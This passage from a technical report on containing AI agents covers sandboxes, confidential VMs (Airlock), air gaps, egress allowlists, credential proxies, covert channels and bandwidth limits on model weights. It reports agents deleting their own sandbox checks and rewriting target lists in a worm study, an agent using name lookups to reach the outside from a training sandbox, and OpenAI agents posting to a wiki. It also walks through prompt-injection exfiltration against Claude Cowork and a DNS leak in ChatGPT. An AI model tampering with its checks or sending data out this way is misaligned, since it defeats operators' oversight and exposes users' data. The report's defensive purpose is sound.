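| gVisor | Substitute kernel in front of the host's | 84 | 3, no escapes | About 200 ms | Some programs fail because the Sentry lacks certain calls |
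| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | 55 | 2, both able to affect the host | About 100 ms | Linux programs; needs hardware support for virtual machines |

Allowing fewer system calls limits the code an attacker can reach, but not the number of flaws in that code. A high count of known vulnerabilities can also mean that more people are looking for them.

Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Isolation accounts for little of that time. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) measured 568 milliseconds to start a Docker container on a cloud server, only 8 to 10 of which were spent creating the separate views of the system. *Readie* (2026) attributes the long start-up of existing AI sandboxes to loading packages and data, and shortens it by using snapshots of prepared sandboxes.

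After start-up, calls to the model are usually the slowest part of an agent's work. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40 per cent slower, while each call to the model took 0.5 to 3 seconds. For agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, speed is a weak reason to prefer a shared kernel, though compatibility can be a better one.

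### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

Anderson's second requirement, that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, explains why these methods keep their checks outside the program being isolated. Landlock's checks are in the kernel, which the script can call but not edit. Firecracker's are on the host, outside the virtual machine. An agent could tamper with a check stored in its own files.

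For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested self-copying AI agents in a closed network. The agents' source code contained a list of machines they were not to touch and a check that they were running inside a virtual machine. Agents sometimes rewrote the list, and several times they deleted the check. Neither change let them out, because the host enforced the limits on network traffic. The researchers' rule was that code under an agent's control must never enforce that agent's sandbox.

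*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the rule to everyday coding jobs. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card. Its only links to the outside are a few channels to a program on the host, which decides on every connection and every changed file. The design treats even its own helper program inside the microVM as hostile. The host checks the commands it starts in the microVM, but not any further commands those start. It also does not assess what the agent sends to a permitted site.

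This arrangement still makes one large assumption, that the host is sound. An agent that escapes from the virtual machine arrives on the same machine as the program that enforces the rules.

### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, aims to remove that assumption. It assumes that the agent has taken over its whole virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host's operating system may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent.

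Airlock relies on two confidential virtual machines. The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change everything in its memory. With a confidential one, the processor and a layer of trusted firmware prevent this, although the host still controls when the virtual machine runs and what resources it gets. One of the two, the workload machine, runs the agent and its tools. The other, the Airlock machine, holds the rules and handles all of the agent's input and output. The firmware lets the workload machine share memory only with the Airlock machine, and neither the agent nor the host can change this while the machines are running.

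The test script's two requests now take a longer route:

1. The script calls the workload machine's kernel, which gets all its files through a virtual device that the Airlock machine operates.
2. The kernel writes each request into the shared memory, and the firmware notifies the Airlock machine without involving the host.
3. The Airlock machine treats the request as hostile input. It looks up the name only within the folder that it serves, so that a crafted name cannot lead elsewhere, and compares it with the policy.
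4. It returns the contents of the settings file, refuses the key and logs both decisions.

An agent that controls the workload kernel can forge requests in step 2 but cannot alter step 3. Similarly, the Airlock machine opens each permitted network connection itself, adds passwords that the agent never holds, and sends its log to an outside service that does not allow changes.

#### The prototype and its costs

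When the team built Airlock, no processor with the required Arm security features was on sale. They used an emulator to check that the design worked, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, with software imitating the missing protections. The tests therefore give an idea of the performance overhead but cannot confirm that the hardware boundary holds.

The team ran the agent OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, with and without Airlock. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock, up 7 per cent from 85.7 without it. The work on the board, excluding the model and other remote services, rose by 33 per cent, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Users would notice this less because calls to the model took more than 70 per cent of the total time. Switching on the outside log brought the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because every new encrypted web connection waited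 about a quarter of a second for its log entry. The samples were small and the agent's behaviour varied. The disk-heavy tasks, for example, finished 4 per cent sooner under Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps. The team did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Some operations slowed down more. Bulk transfers between the two machines were 51 to 70 per cent slower than the same transfers within one machine, though very short messages were slightly faster. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, the delay grew to 2.5 times the original. Start-up time may not be a serious obstacle, since *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) found that containers did not inherently start more slowly in confidential virtual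 machines than in ordinary ones.

#### What Airlock does not guarantee

Airlock checks whether the policy permits an action but cannot assess the action's purpose, so an agent can still misuse any project or remote service that the policy opens to it. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, and a host that will not run the machines. Stored data needs separate protection against being replaced with an older copy.

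Covert channels of the kind Lampson described remain. The workload machine still has to contact the host for a few hardware functions, and an agent cooperating with the host could hide data in the content or timing of those contacts. The agent and host could also signal each other through the load on shared parts of the processor.

The Airlock machine is another weak point. If an attacker takes it over, the rules and passwords are no longer protected, and only the log entries already stored elsewhere remain reliable. Its trusted computing base includes a Linux kernel, so it is not small by Anderson's standard, though the agent can reach it only through two devices. The prototype adds about 12,600 lines of code, most in trusted parts. In Anthropic's experience, containment failed in new custom-built components of this kind.

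### Separate machines, air gaps and one-way links

An agent running on its own computer doesn't share a processor with other workloads, and if it escapes its virtual machine, it reaches only a computer with nothing else on it. That computer is still connected to a network. An air gap removes the network cable and any wireless connection, which stops every attack that needs a live link, in either direction.

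An air gap is less practical for an AI agent than for most programs. Each task in the Airlock tests opened 14.6 encrypted web connections on average, mostly to reach the model. An air-gapped agent cannot call a model in another company's data centre, so the operator needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and enough processors to run the model inside the gap. This is feasible for a developer testing its own model, but not for most people who want a bug fixed.

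A data diode is a compromise between an air gap and an ordinary connection, permitting traffic in one direction only. A typical one has a light transmitter on one side of an optical fibre and a receiver on the other, with no component that could send light back, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. Ordinary internet connections need replies, so a computer on each side of the diode has to imitate the other end of the connection. Because the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, operators add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

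A data diode's protection depends on its direction. An outward diode lets an isolated laboratory export results and logs without letting anyone outside send commands in through it, but it doesn't stop leaks. An inward diode lets in tasks and updates and blocks leaks through that link, so results have to leave some other way, perhaps on a screen that a person reads. Neither diode restricts content, so harmful code can still travel in the permitted direction.

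#### How the gap reopens

An isolated machine still needs repairs, new data and security updates. In 2008, an infected flash drive carried malicious software into classified US military networks, as William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed in 2010. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It also spread on removable drives, so it could reach equipment with no internet connection. A technician's laptop can also carry malicious software to an isolated machine, and a temporary link for remote diagnosis can remain in place long after the repair.

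Software updates are harder to police because staff install them on purpose. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted hidden code into updates for Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so a signature check would not have detected the tampering. The code depended on instructions from outside, so an air gap would have left it largely harmless. A capable AI agent can choose its next step without outside instructions, so an air gap used to contain one must also control outgoing data, and every drive leaving the laboratory needs the same scrutiny as one entering it.

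#### Shielded and secret rooms

Computers also give off radio waves, and in 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could use them to reconstruct a screen's picture from a distance. A shielded room has a continuous metal skin and filters on its power and data lines, which weaken these signals until a receiver outside cannot detect them. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have since shown that malicious software on an air-gapped computer can deliberately send data through radio emissions, heat or fan noise. Data rates are generally low, and the receiver has to be close. Metal walls stop the radio signals, but protecting against sound and heat requires keeping other devices at a distance or banning them from the room.

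US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705 (2010) and its technical specifications set the rules for these rooms. An official must accredit each room before use. The walls have to resist break-ins and muffle speech, with stricter soundproofing where people use loudspeakers or video calls. The room needs an intrusion alarm and controlled entry, and personal phones normally stay outside. A specialist decides whether it also needs radio shielding, so many rooms have none.

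These rules should not be copied whole for an AI sandbox, because they mainly keep people from entering, listening or carrying material away. A SCIF can contain computers connected to a large classified network, and its walls do not contain a program running on one of those computers.

### RAND's highest security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, combines several of these measures to protect model weights from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The report defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and level 5 should stop those organisations' highest-priority operations.

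Three of the measures that RAND considers critical against the strongest attackers concern isolation. RAND recommends that developers train and study models on completely isolated networks, physically limit how fast data can leave any network that holds model weights, and develop hardware that stores the weights and answers queries without releasing them. RAND warned that such measures would take years and urged companies to begin early.

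The speed limit works because model weights are large. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to leave, which gives staff time to notice. The limit also hinders a model that tries to copy itself out. It doesn't protect passwords or short messages, which are small enough to get out almost immediately.

Anthropic reported a step in this direction in May 2025, when it introduced early limits on the rate of outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. The security standard it adopted then did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically, so it fell short of RAND's top levels. Airlock makes progress on a related problem by putting a hardware boundary around an agent's input and output, but in the tests the weights were elsewhere, in OpenAI's data centres.

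### How malware laboratories contain live samples

Malware analysts have to run programs they expect to be harmful. They usually store samples in encrypted archives, so that nobody starts one by accident, and run them in disposable virtual machines that they restore to a clean snapshot afterwards. Network access is difficult to set up because a sample may do nothing worth studying without a connection, but may attack other people's computers if it has a normal one.

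*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes six years of running a malware laboratory. The system starts by blocking all network traffic. As the analyst learns what a sample does, they add rules to allow, slow, drop, alter or redirect each kind of connection. Redirected traffic can go to a machine inside the laboratory that imitates the intended victim. The paper also reports that other researchers often treated containment superficially or ignored it.

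#### Four layers around an AI worm

Guan and colleagues built on the same practices for their 2026 worm study. All the agents ran in virtual machines on a closed network of 33 machines, and four layers enforced from the host surrounded them:

1. A firewall refuses all traffic from the virtual machines unless a rule permits it. Machines in the same experiment can reach one another, and web requests go to the second layer.
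2. A proxy, a server that handles requests on the agents' behalf, answers web requests from copies of pages saved in advance. It does not contact the real sites.
3. Before starting the agents, the researchers also block outgoing connections from the servers themselves, apart from a few approved ones, in case a rule in the first two layers fails.
4. Each agent must obtain a launch permit from a service on the host, which refuses any request from outside the test network. A separate program keeps checking the containment rules, and the service issues no permits while any of them is broken.

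The researchers describe the fourth layer as protection against accidents, such as starting the worm on someone's laptop, because anyone with the source code could remove that layer. No agent got out of the network.

The four layers are less independent than they look when checked for shared causes, as in the previous section. The firewall, the proxy and the permit service all rely on the host, so an agent that broke out of its virtual machine could threaten all three. Guan and colleagues accept this and name the virtual machine boundary as the main remaining weakness. They could not use a minimal virtual machine monitor such as Firecracker, because some machines ran Windows and others needed a graphics processor to run the model. Five machines had direct access to one, an arrangement that cloud companies avoid for untrusted customers.

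A review after the experiments found one more gap, which the researchers had missed even though they designed the laboratory to hold a hostile program. A firewall rule identified traffic by its claimed source address instead of the connection it arrived on, so one-way messages with a forged address could have reached a few services on the host. The researchers rated the risk as low and recommended a stricter rule.

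### Agents that run without a sandbox

Many people run coding agents without isolation. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Among these users, 26 (38.2 per cent) ran the agents in a sandbox, 7 (10.3 per cent) had done so in the past, and 35 (51.5 per cent) never had. Among the non-users of sandboxes, 60 per cent had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

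The survey was informal. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and warns against generalising from the results. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use could well be lower in the wider population.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Their complaints had little to do with speed. Some of this friction comes from the isolation itself, since a sandbox that shared every file and login would protect very little.

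Prasakis's own microVM sandbox for macOS, SideKernel, accepts some risk in exchange for convenience. It automatically shares the folder where the user starts it, and the agent can read, change or destroy anything there. It also makes any network service the agent starts, including a malicious one, available on the user's computer. Outgoing internet access is on by default. Users can turn it off, leaving only the connection to the model, but they cannot yet allow a package registry while blocking everything else.

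## Controlling network, file and credential access

Most coding jobs need something between SideKernel's two network settings. The coding agent has to download a package, read the project, log in to the service that hosts the code and hand back its edits. Each task needs an opening in the boundary, and each opening can allow more than the operator intended. A connection for downloads can also send data out. A login that lets the agent fetch a project may also let it delete the project, and an edited file may contain commands that another program runs later.

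Operators therefore start by refusing everything, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and then open only the paths that the job requires.

### How a default-deny network handles a request

Egress is traffic leaving the sandbox for other machines. The usual control on it is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else refused. Ghosh documents each step of such a system for Tracekit Box, where a proxy on the host makes every connection for the agent. Suppose the agent installs a package from a registry on the allowlist:

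1. The installer gives the registry's name to the proxy, because it cannot look up or contact the address itself.
2. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist and looks up its numerical address.
3. The proxy stops if the address belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service, which hands out credentials to programs on a cloud machine. An entry on the allowlist cannot override this rule.
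4. A separate program that the agent cannot reach checks the connection against its own rules and signs a record of the decision.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked. If it looked up the name a second time, the answer might have changed.
6. Before forwarding any data, the proxy confirms that the encrypted connection names the same server as the original request.

A request for an unlisted destination waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. The proxy looks up the domain name only after approval. An earlier lookup could leak data placed in the name, even if no connection followed, because the domain name system passes each query to servers chosen by the domain's owner.

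Until February 2026, the environment in which ChatGPT ran code blocked direct connections but still allowed name lookups, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). In a demonstration, a customised ChatGPT acted as a doctor and interpreted a patient's laboratory results. The researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user that the file had not gone anywhere. Trust in the network block had weakened the consent safeguard, because the model operated on the assumption that its environment could not send data out and so did not treat the leak as a transfer that needed the user's consent. OpenAI had already found the problem itself and completed the fix on 20 February. Ghosh cites a later OpenAI report of a research agent that used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a training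 sandbox.

The log also has limits. In one demonstration of Tracekit Box, the signed record covered seven commands and 39 connection decisions, including one connection held for approval that never came, but on most encrypted connections the proxy sees only the server's name and port. The record therefore shows where that data went but not what it contained. Anthropic warns that if a planted instruction makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

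Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its scripted end-to-end tests, which included refusing access to a metadata address and allowing an installation from a permitted registry. Nobody has yet published a test in which a capable agent tries to escape, and Ghosh did not measure how much checking each connection slows it down.

### An approved address permits everything it offers

An allowlist approves destinations, but a single destination usually offers more than one service. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine and has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allowlist. In the attack the report described, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other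 files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved destination.

Every component had worked as designed, but permission to call the model had also allowed file uploads to any account. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities, since it opens every function available at that address.

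To fix this, Cowork gives each virtual machine its own token, a string of characters that identifies the session to the server. A second proxy now inspects traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use a key planted by an attacker. It also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. Tracekit Box inspects comparable traffic from the host.

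The same question applies to every entry on the list. The first row below comes from Anthropic's case, and the others apply the same reasoning to destinations a coding agent commonly needs.

| Permitted destination | Intended use | What else it may allow | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls to the model | Uploading files to someone else's account | Accept only the session's own token |
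| Package registry | Downloading packages | Publishing a package that contains private data | Use a read-only mirror |
| Code-hosting service | Fetching one project | Creating a public project or posting comments | Use a token limited to that project |
| Web search | Reading pages | Sending data inside the search terms | Serve saved copies of pages |

A common shortcut is to block everything except requests to read a page, but this depends on every website treating those requests as read-only, and some do not. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had found a wiki that accepted edits through such requests.

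To enforce a narrower rule, the proxy usually has to decrypt and read the request. Operators can have Tracekit Box decrypt traffic to every permitted site so that they can see what leaves the sandbox, but this breaks programs that accept only a particular certificate from the server. By default, it decrypts only traffic to sites for which it holds a secret.

### Package mirrors and caches

A package mirror is a server where the operator keeps copies of software packages, so the sandbox does not have to contact the public registry. A web cache does the same for web pages. Both reduce direct contact with the internet, but each is connected to the sandbox and usually to the internet as well. If an agent can choose which addresses the mirror fetches, the sandbox has internet access regardless of its own filter.

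OpenAI had built its research sandboxes on this pattern. They installed packages through internal mirrors, and some could also read the web through a centrally controlled cache. Many used one shared credential for the mirror, and the mirror was the main route to the internet in the July 2026 incident. It was in effect part of the boundary and needed the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

An agent can sometimes relay data through an allowed service without exploiting a flaw in it. Ghosh points out that the public proxy for packages in the Go programming language fetches code from whatever server a package's name refers to, so an agent with access to the proxy can pass data to a server that is not on the allowlist. Tracekit Box cannot prevent this while the proxy remains on the list, and the only remedy Ghosh offers is to shorten the allowlist.

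Agents should be able to read from a mirror but not write to it, which also stops them from leaving messages for later runs. Each run should have its own credential, so that the log shows which run made a request and the operator can revoke that run's credential without affecting the others. A separate machine should restrict the mirror's outgoing connections to an allowlist, because an attacker who controls the mirror also controls any filter running on it.

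The strictest version replaces the live connection with saved copies, as Guan and colleagues' worm laboratory did for pages. This removes the relay, but the copies become outdated, and an agent cannot install a package that nobody copied beforehand.

After the incident, OpenAI moved towards this stricter design for its riskiest work. It now uses technical controls to deny high-risk workloads direct and indirect internet access, and lets them use only a cached service for particular tasks. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service case by case. OpenAI also requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. OpenAI has not published results showing how well the new arrangement withstands its own agents.

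### Which files the agent can read, change and delete

The simplest file rule is a list of folders the agent can access, but there are different kinds of access. Claude Cowork offers three modes. Read-only mode lets the agent use files but not change them, and read-write mode allows any change. The third mode allows reading and writing but not deletion, which suits a folder where the agent should add or revise documents without removing any. Backups are still needed in this mode because an agent that can write to a file may still be able to replace its contents with nonsense.

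A read-only folder prevents damage but not disclosure. If the agent can read a confidential contract and has a connection that accepts uploads, it can send the contract out without changing anything on the disk. The approved-domain case worked this way.

Symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, are a well-known way around this check because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. The software must follow the link and check where it leads. If it checks only the link's own location, the link can give access to the rest of the disk. Anthropic also lets companies set central limits on which folders their employees can share with Cowork.

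Write access can let an agent run programs outside its sandbox. Many projects contain settings files with commands that other software runs, for instance when someone opens the project or uploads a change. If an agent edits one of these files inside the sandbox, the command may run later on a developer's computer, outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related flaw in Claude Code. The program processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could run code as soon as the user opened it. Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before processing the material.

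Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project that leaves out common types of credential file. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a list of edits, and the separate signing program decides on every file before the host writes any of them to the real project. Changes to files that control automated builds or the agent's next run need the operator's explicit consent. The host also checks that nobody has altered the project in the meantime. If a write fails halfway, Tracekit Box reports which files it has already changed but does not restore them.

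### The February 2026 exercise

In an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that leaked the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise shows the risk of leaving both files and network access unrestricted. The other layers had little basis for stopping the leak because the instruction came from the user. A better-behaved model might not have helped much, since the prompt read like routine setup work, and Anthropic thought a human contractor would have carried out the same script. Requiring the employee's approval would have meant relying on the person the researcher had already deceived.

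Limits on the environment do not depend on anyone recognising the trick. A file rule hiding the credentials would have left Claude with no credentials to send, and a network rule blocking the unfamiliar address would have stopped the transfer. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes this kind of isolation as something "no prompt-level instruction can grant or revoke".

Either rule would have stopped this prompt, but having both covers attacks that one would miss. An attacker with an account at a permitted service could have given Claude an address that the network filter accepts, and the file rule would still have stopped the attack. Developers sometimes leave passwords inside the project that the agent needs to read, where the file rule can't protect them and the network rule is the remaining protection.

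After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat. Someone then noticed that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the discussion had exposed more agents to the malicious instruction. The team added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that it would notice if one of them picked it up.

### Credentials the agent can use but not copy

The agent has to log in to some services, so hiding every credential from it is not practical. The first precaution, following the principle of least privilege, is to give it a weaker credential than the user's own. A developer's personal token might work for a year and allow changes to every project the developer can reach. The agent's token could expire after an hour and only allow it to read one project.

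Short token lifetimes give limited protection against a misbehaving agent, because an hour is plenty of time to misuse a token. They are more useful against a thief who finds the token later, in a log or a leaked file. Restricting the token's permissions limits the damage in both cases.

Operators can also restrict where a token works. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described rules that reject operations on its most sensitive systems if they come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. A thief would have to act from inside Anthropic's network, but an agent already inside would not face this obstacle.

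The second precaution is to keep the real secret outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork leaves the user's passwords in the host's keychain, an encrypted store, and gives the virtual machine only its session token. That token has fewer permissions than the user's login and can be cancelled without disabling the login.

Tracekit Box extends the idea to other companies' services. The operator gives the real token to the host and links it to an exact site and to one header, a labelled field at the top of a web request. The agent receives a meaningless placeholder, which it uses as if it were the token. Each request then goes through these steps:

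1. The agent's program puts the placeholder in the header where the token belongs and sends the request.
2. The proxy checks that the request is going to the linked site and that the placeholder is in the linked header.
3. If both are correct, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, forwards the request and records the use by name, without the token's value.
4. The proxy removes the token from the site's reply, in case the site repeats it.

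The proxy blocks any request it can read that carries the placeholder in the wrong header or to the wrong site. The placeholder could leak over connections the proxy cannot read, but it would be useless to whoever received it. In Ghosh's tests, a server at the linked address received the real token while the agent's machine held only the placeholder, and the proxy refused a request that carried the placeholder in a different header.

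A credential proxy prevents the agent from taking the token, but the agent can still ask the proxy to use it for any action the site permits. If the token can be used to delete a project, the agent can delete the project without seeing the token. A credential proxy is therefore most useful when the token has narrow permissions.

The proxy also becomes a valuable target, because it holds all the secrets and reads hostile input. Ghosh tested the project's parsers with large amounts of malformed data and found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy. The worst could have sent a real token to a different site while the log showed the approved one. Ghosh fixed all nine before publishing. Such code, like Anthropic's custom network filter, should get as much testing as the virtual machine around the agent.

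### Covert channels

Even with these controls, some information can leave through covert channels, the unintended signals that Lampson described. Millen (1987) traced them to sources of information that the access rules do not cover. For example, the error message returned when access is refused can reveal something about the requested object.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, sets out how much of this leakage to tolerate. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* distinguishes two types. In a storage channel, one program writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. For example, one program could fill and empty a shared disk while another checks whether there is space. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource, and another measures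 the resulting delays.

The guideline grades channels by bandwidth, or how much information they can carry per second. It classes bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, since removing them can be very expensive and can slow the system. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

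Even a strongly isolated sandbox such as Airlock leaves some covert channels open. For example, the order and timing of an agent's permitted requests can carry information to anyone who sees the receiving server's log. Slowing the traffic or adding random delays reduces the bandwidth of these channels but also slows legitimate work.

### Which secrets a bandwidth limit protects

Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the size of the secret, because the time needed to leak it is its size in bits divided by the rate. One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, so leaking it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. At 100 bits per second, it takes about 2,500 years, but a 256-bit encryption key takes only 2.6 seconds.

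| Secret | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 93 days | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| Document, 1 megabyte | 8 seconds | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | Under a thousandth of a second | 2.6 seconds | About 4 minutes |

A bandwidth limit can therefore protect model weights and other very large collections of data, such as a full training set, but it does little even for ordinary documents. A key can leak in minutes through a channel that would usually be acceptable under the Orange Book. Small secrets have to stay out of the sandbox altogether, and the operator needs to be able to replace them quickly.

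The 93-day figure also depends on two conditions. The limit has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes, because an attacker who could use 93 machines at 1 megabit per second each would need only one day. Someone also has to notice the theft while it is happening, because otherwise the limit only delays the loss.

A company that sells access to its model faces a harder problem, because its servers must send answers to customers. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt predicted that the servers running a company's most powerful model would send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over the model's lifetime than the weights contain. To steal the weights, an attacker would then need a large share of the outgoing traffic, which might be an obstacle even if a strict upload limit proved impractical.

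Later estimates suggest a small margin. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's output at roughly a terabyte of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. That averages 93 megabits per second, so if the limit were just high enough to serve customers, a thief who used the whole allowance could copy the weights in about a day. Compressing the answers before they leave would permit a lower limit. If the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the same theft would take about ten days, provided the thief could not compress the weights as well. These figures are rough, and model sizes vary. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

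### How AI companies use bandwidth limits

Anthropic regarded the limits it introduced in May 2025 as more experimental than its other new controls. It expected the permitted rates to fall over time until stealing the model weights without detection became very difficult, even for an intruder who had already compromised many of its systems. The limits were useful immediately because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which helped them detect and respond to problems.

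The limits were still in use in February 2026. Anthropic's risk report presents them as a way to make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, alongside a ban on storing weights outside the protected area and hourly logins for privileged accounts. It describes the limits without giving a rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many days they would add to a theft. Anthropic still did not intend the protections to stop states with new attack methods, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic published another risk report in August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies offensive hacking as the main reason for that report's changes, including those in the appendix on weight security.

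OpenAI's response to the July 2026 incident relies more on detection. The company restricts where approved connections from its research clusters can go, and also monitors them for unusual volumes of data and signs of theft. A volume alarm has the same weakness as a limit on transfer speed, because a stolen password adds almost nothing to the traffic.

In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks if that became necessary. By August 2026, it had built prototype environments to test how much such isolation would reduce productivity, though it had put less work into the physical security. It planned to run some of its models in isolated environments in the near future.

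## Barriers and procedures in high-containment biological laboratories

A sandbox has to let software packages in and edited files out, and each of these openings needs its own safeguard. Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have the same problem, because air, water, samples, equipment and staff must pass in and out. Laboratories have worked on this problem for decades, and several of their failures are publicly documented.

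### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of equipment, building features and working practices. The US levels come from a manual usually called BMBL, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health first published in 1984. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory, but in practice it is more than that because US inspectors use a checklist that combines its criteria with the federal rules on the most dangerous microbes and toxins.

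Each level adds requirements to those of the levels below it. The table follows the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety.

| Level | Microbes | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-studied; not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Handwashing, gloves, no eating or drinking, clean work surfaces |
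| BSL-2 | Cause human disease; moderate risk | Limited access, health programme for staff, a safety cabinet for work that may splash or create aerosols (fine airborne particles) |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | A cabinet for all work with live material, two self-closing doors in a row, air flowing inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment; also related microbes whose risk of spreading is unknown | Sealed rooms, separate ventilation, a protective suit or closed cabinet, a shower on leaving, decontamination of all waste |

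Some AI developers have modelled their own safety levels on these four.

Microbes themselves fall into four risk groups. As Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, explain, group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults, while group 4 is likely to cause serious or lethal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or treat, and also endangers the wider community. It is tempting to match the numbers and send every group 3 microbe to a BSL-3 laboratory. But the risk group describes only the microbe, and the danger also depends on what the staff do with it. BMBL therefore recommends a six-step assessment:

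1. Identify the hazards of the microbe.
2. Identify the hazards of the planned procedures, such as needles or equipment that creates aerosols.
3. Choose the biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. Review the plan with biosafety specialists and other experts.
5. Check that the staff have the necessary skills and that the safety equipment works.
6. Repeat the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

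The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, sets an initial level after the first step and a final one after examining the procedures.

### The WHO manual and the planned work

The fourth edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory biosafety manual*, published in 2020, starts with the risk assessment and then describes the safeguards. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. For each procedure, the assessor records the initial risk, the control measure and the remaining risk.

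The safeguards come in three tiers. According to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, every laboratory must meet core requirements, and it adds heightened or maximum containment measures only where the assessment calls for them. In WHO's COVID-19 example, rapid tests can take place outside a laboratory, while growing the live virus needs much stronger precautions than either a rapid test or a standard genetic test. All three involve the same virus, so a level based on the microbe alone would be too strict for rapid tests or too lax for growing the virus.

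WHO argues that this flexibility makes better use of limited resources. It also requires more judgement from each laboratory. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) supports the approach but warns that people differ in how they perceive risk and how much they tolerate. An inspector can check a fixed list of BSL-3 features fairly quickly, but with a custom set of safeguards they must also check the reasoning behind it.

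Both manuals require an assessment of the work, so they are more alike than this contrast suggests. The main difference is that BMBL then offers four ready-made packages to adjust, whereas the WHO manual has the laboratory add to a set of core requirements.

### A BSL-4 laboratory from the sample outwards

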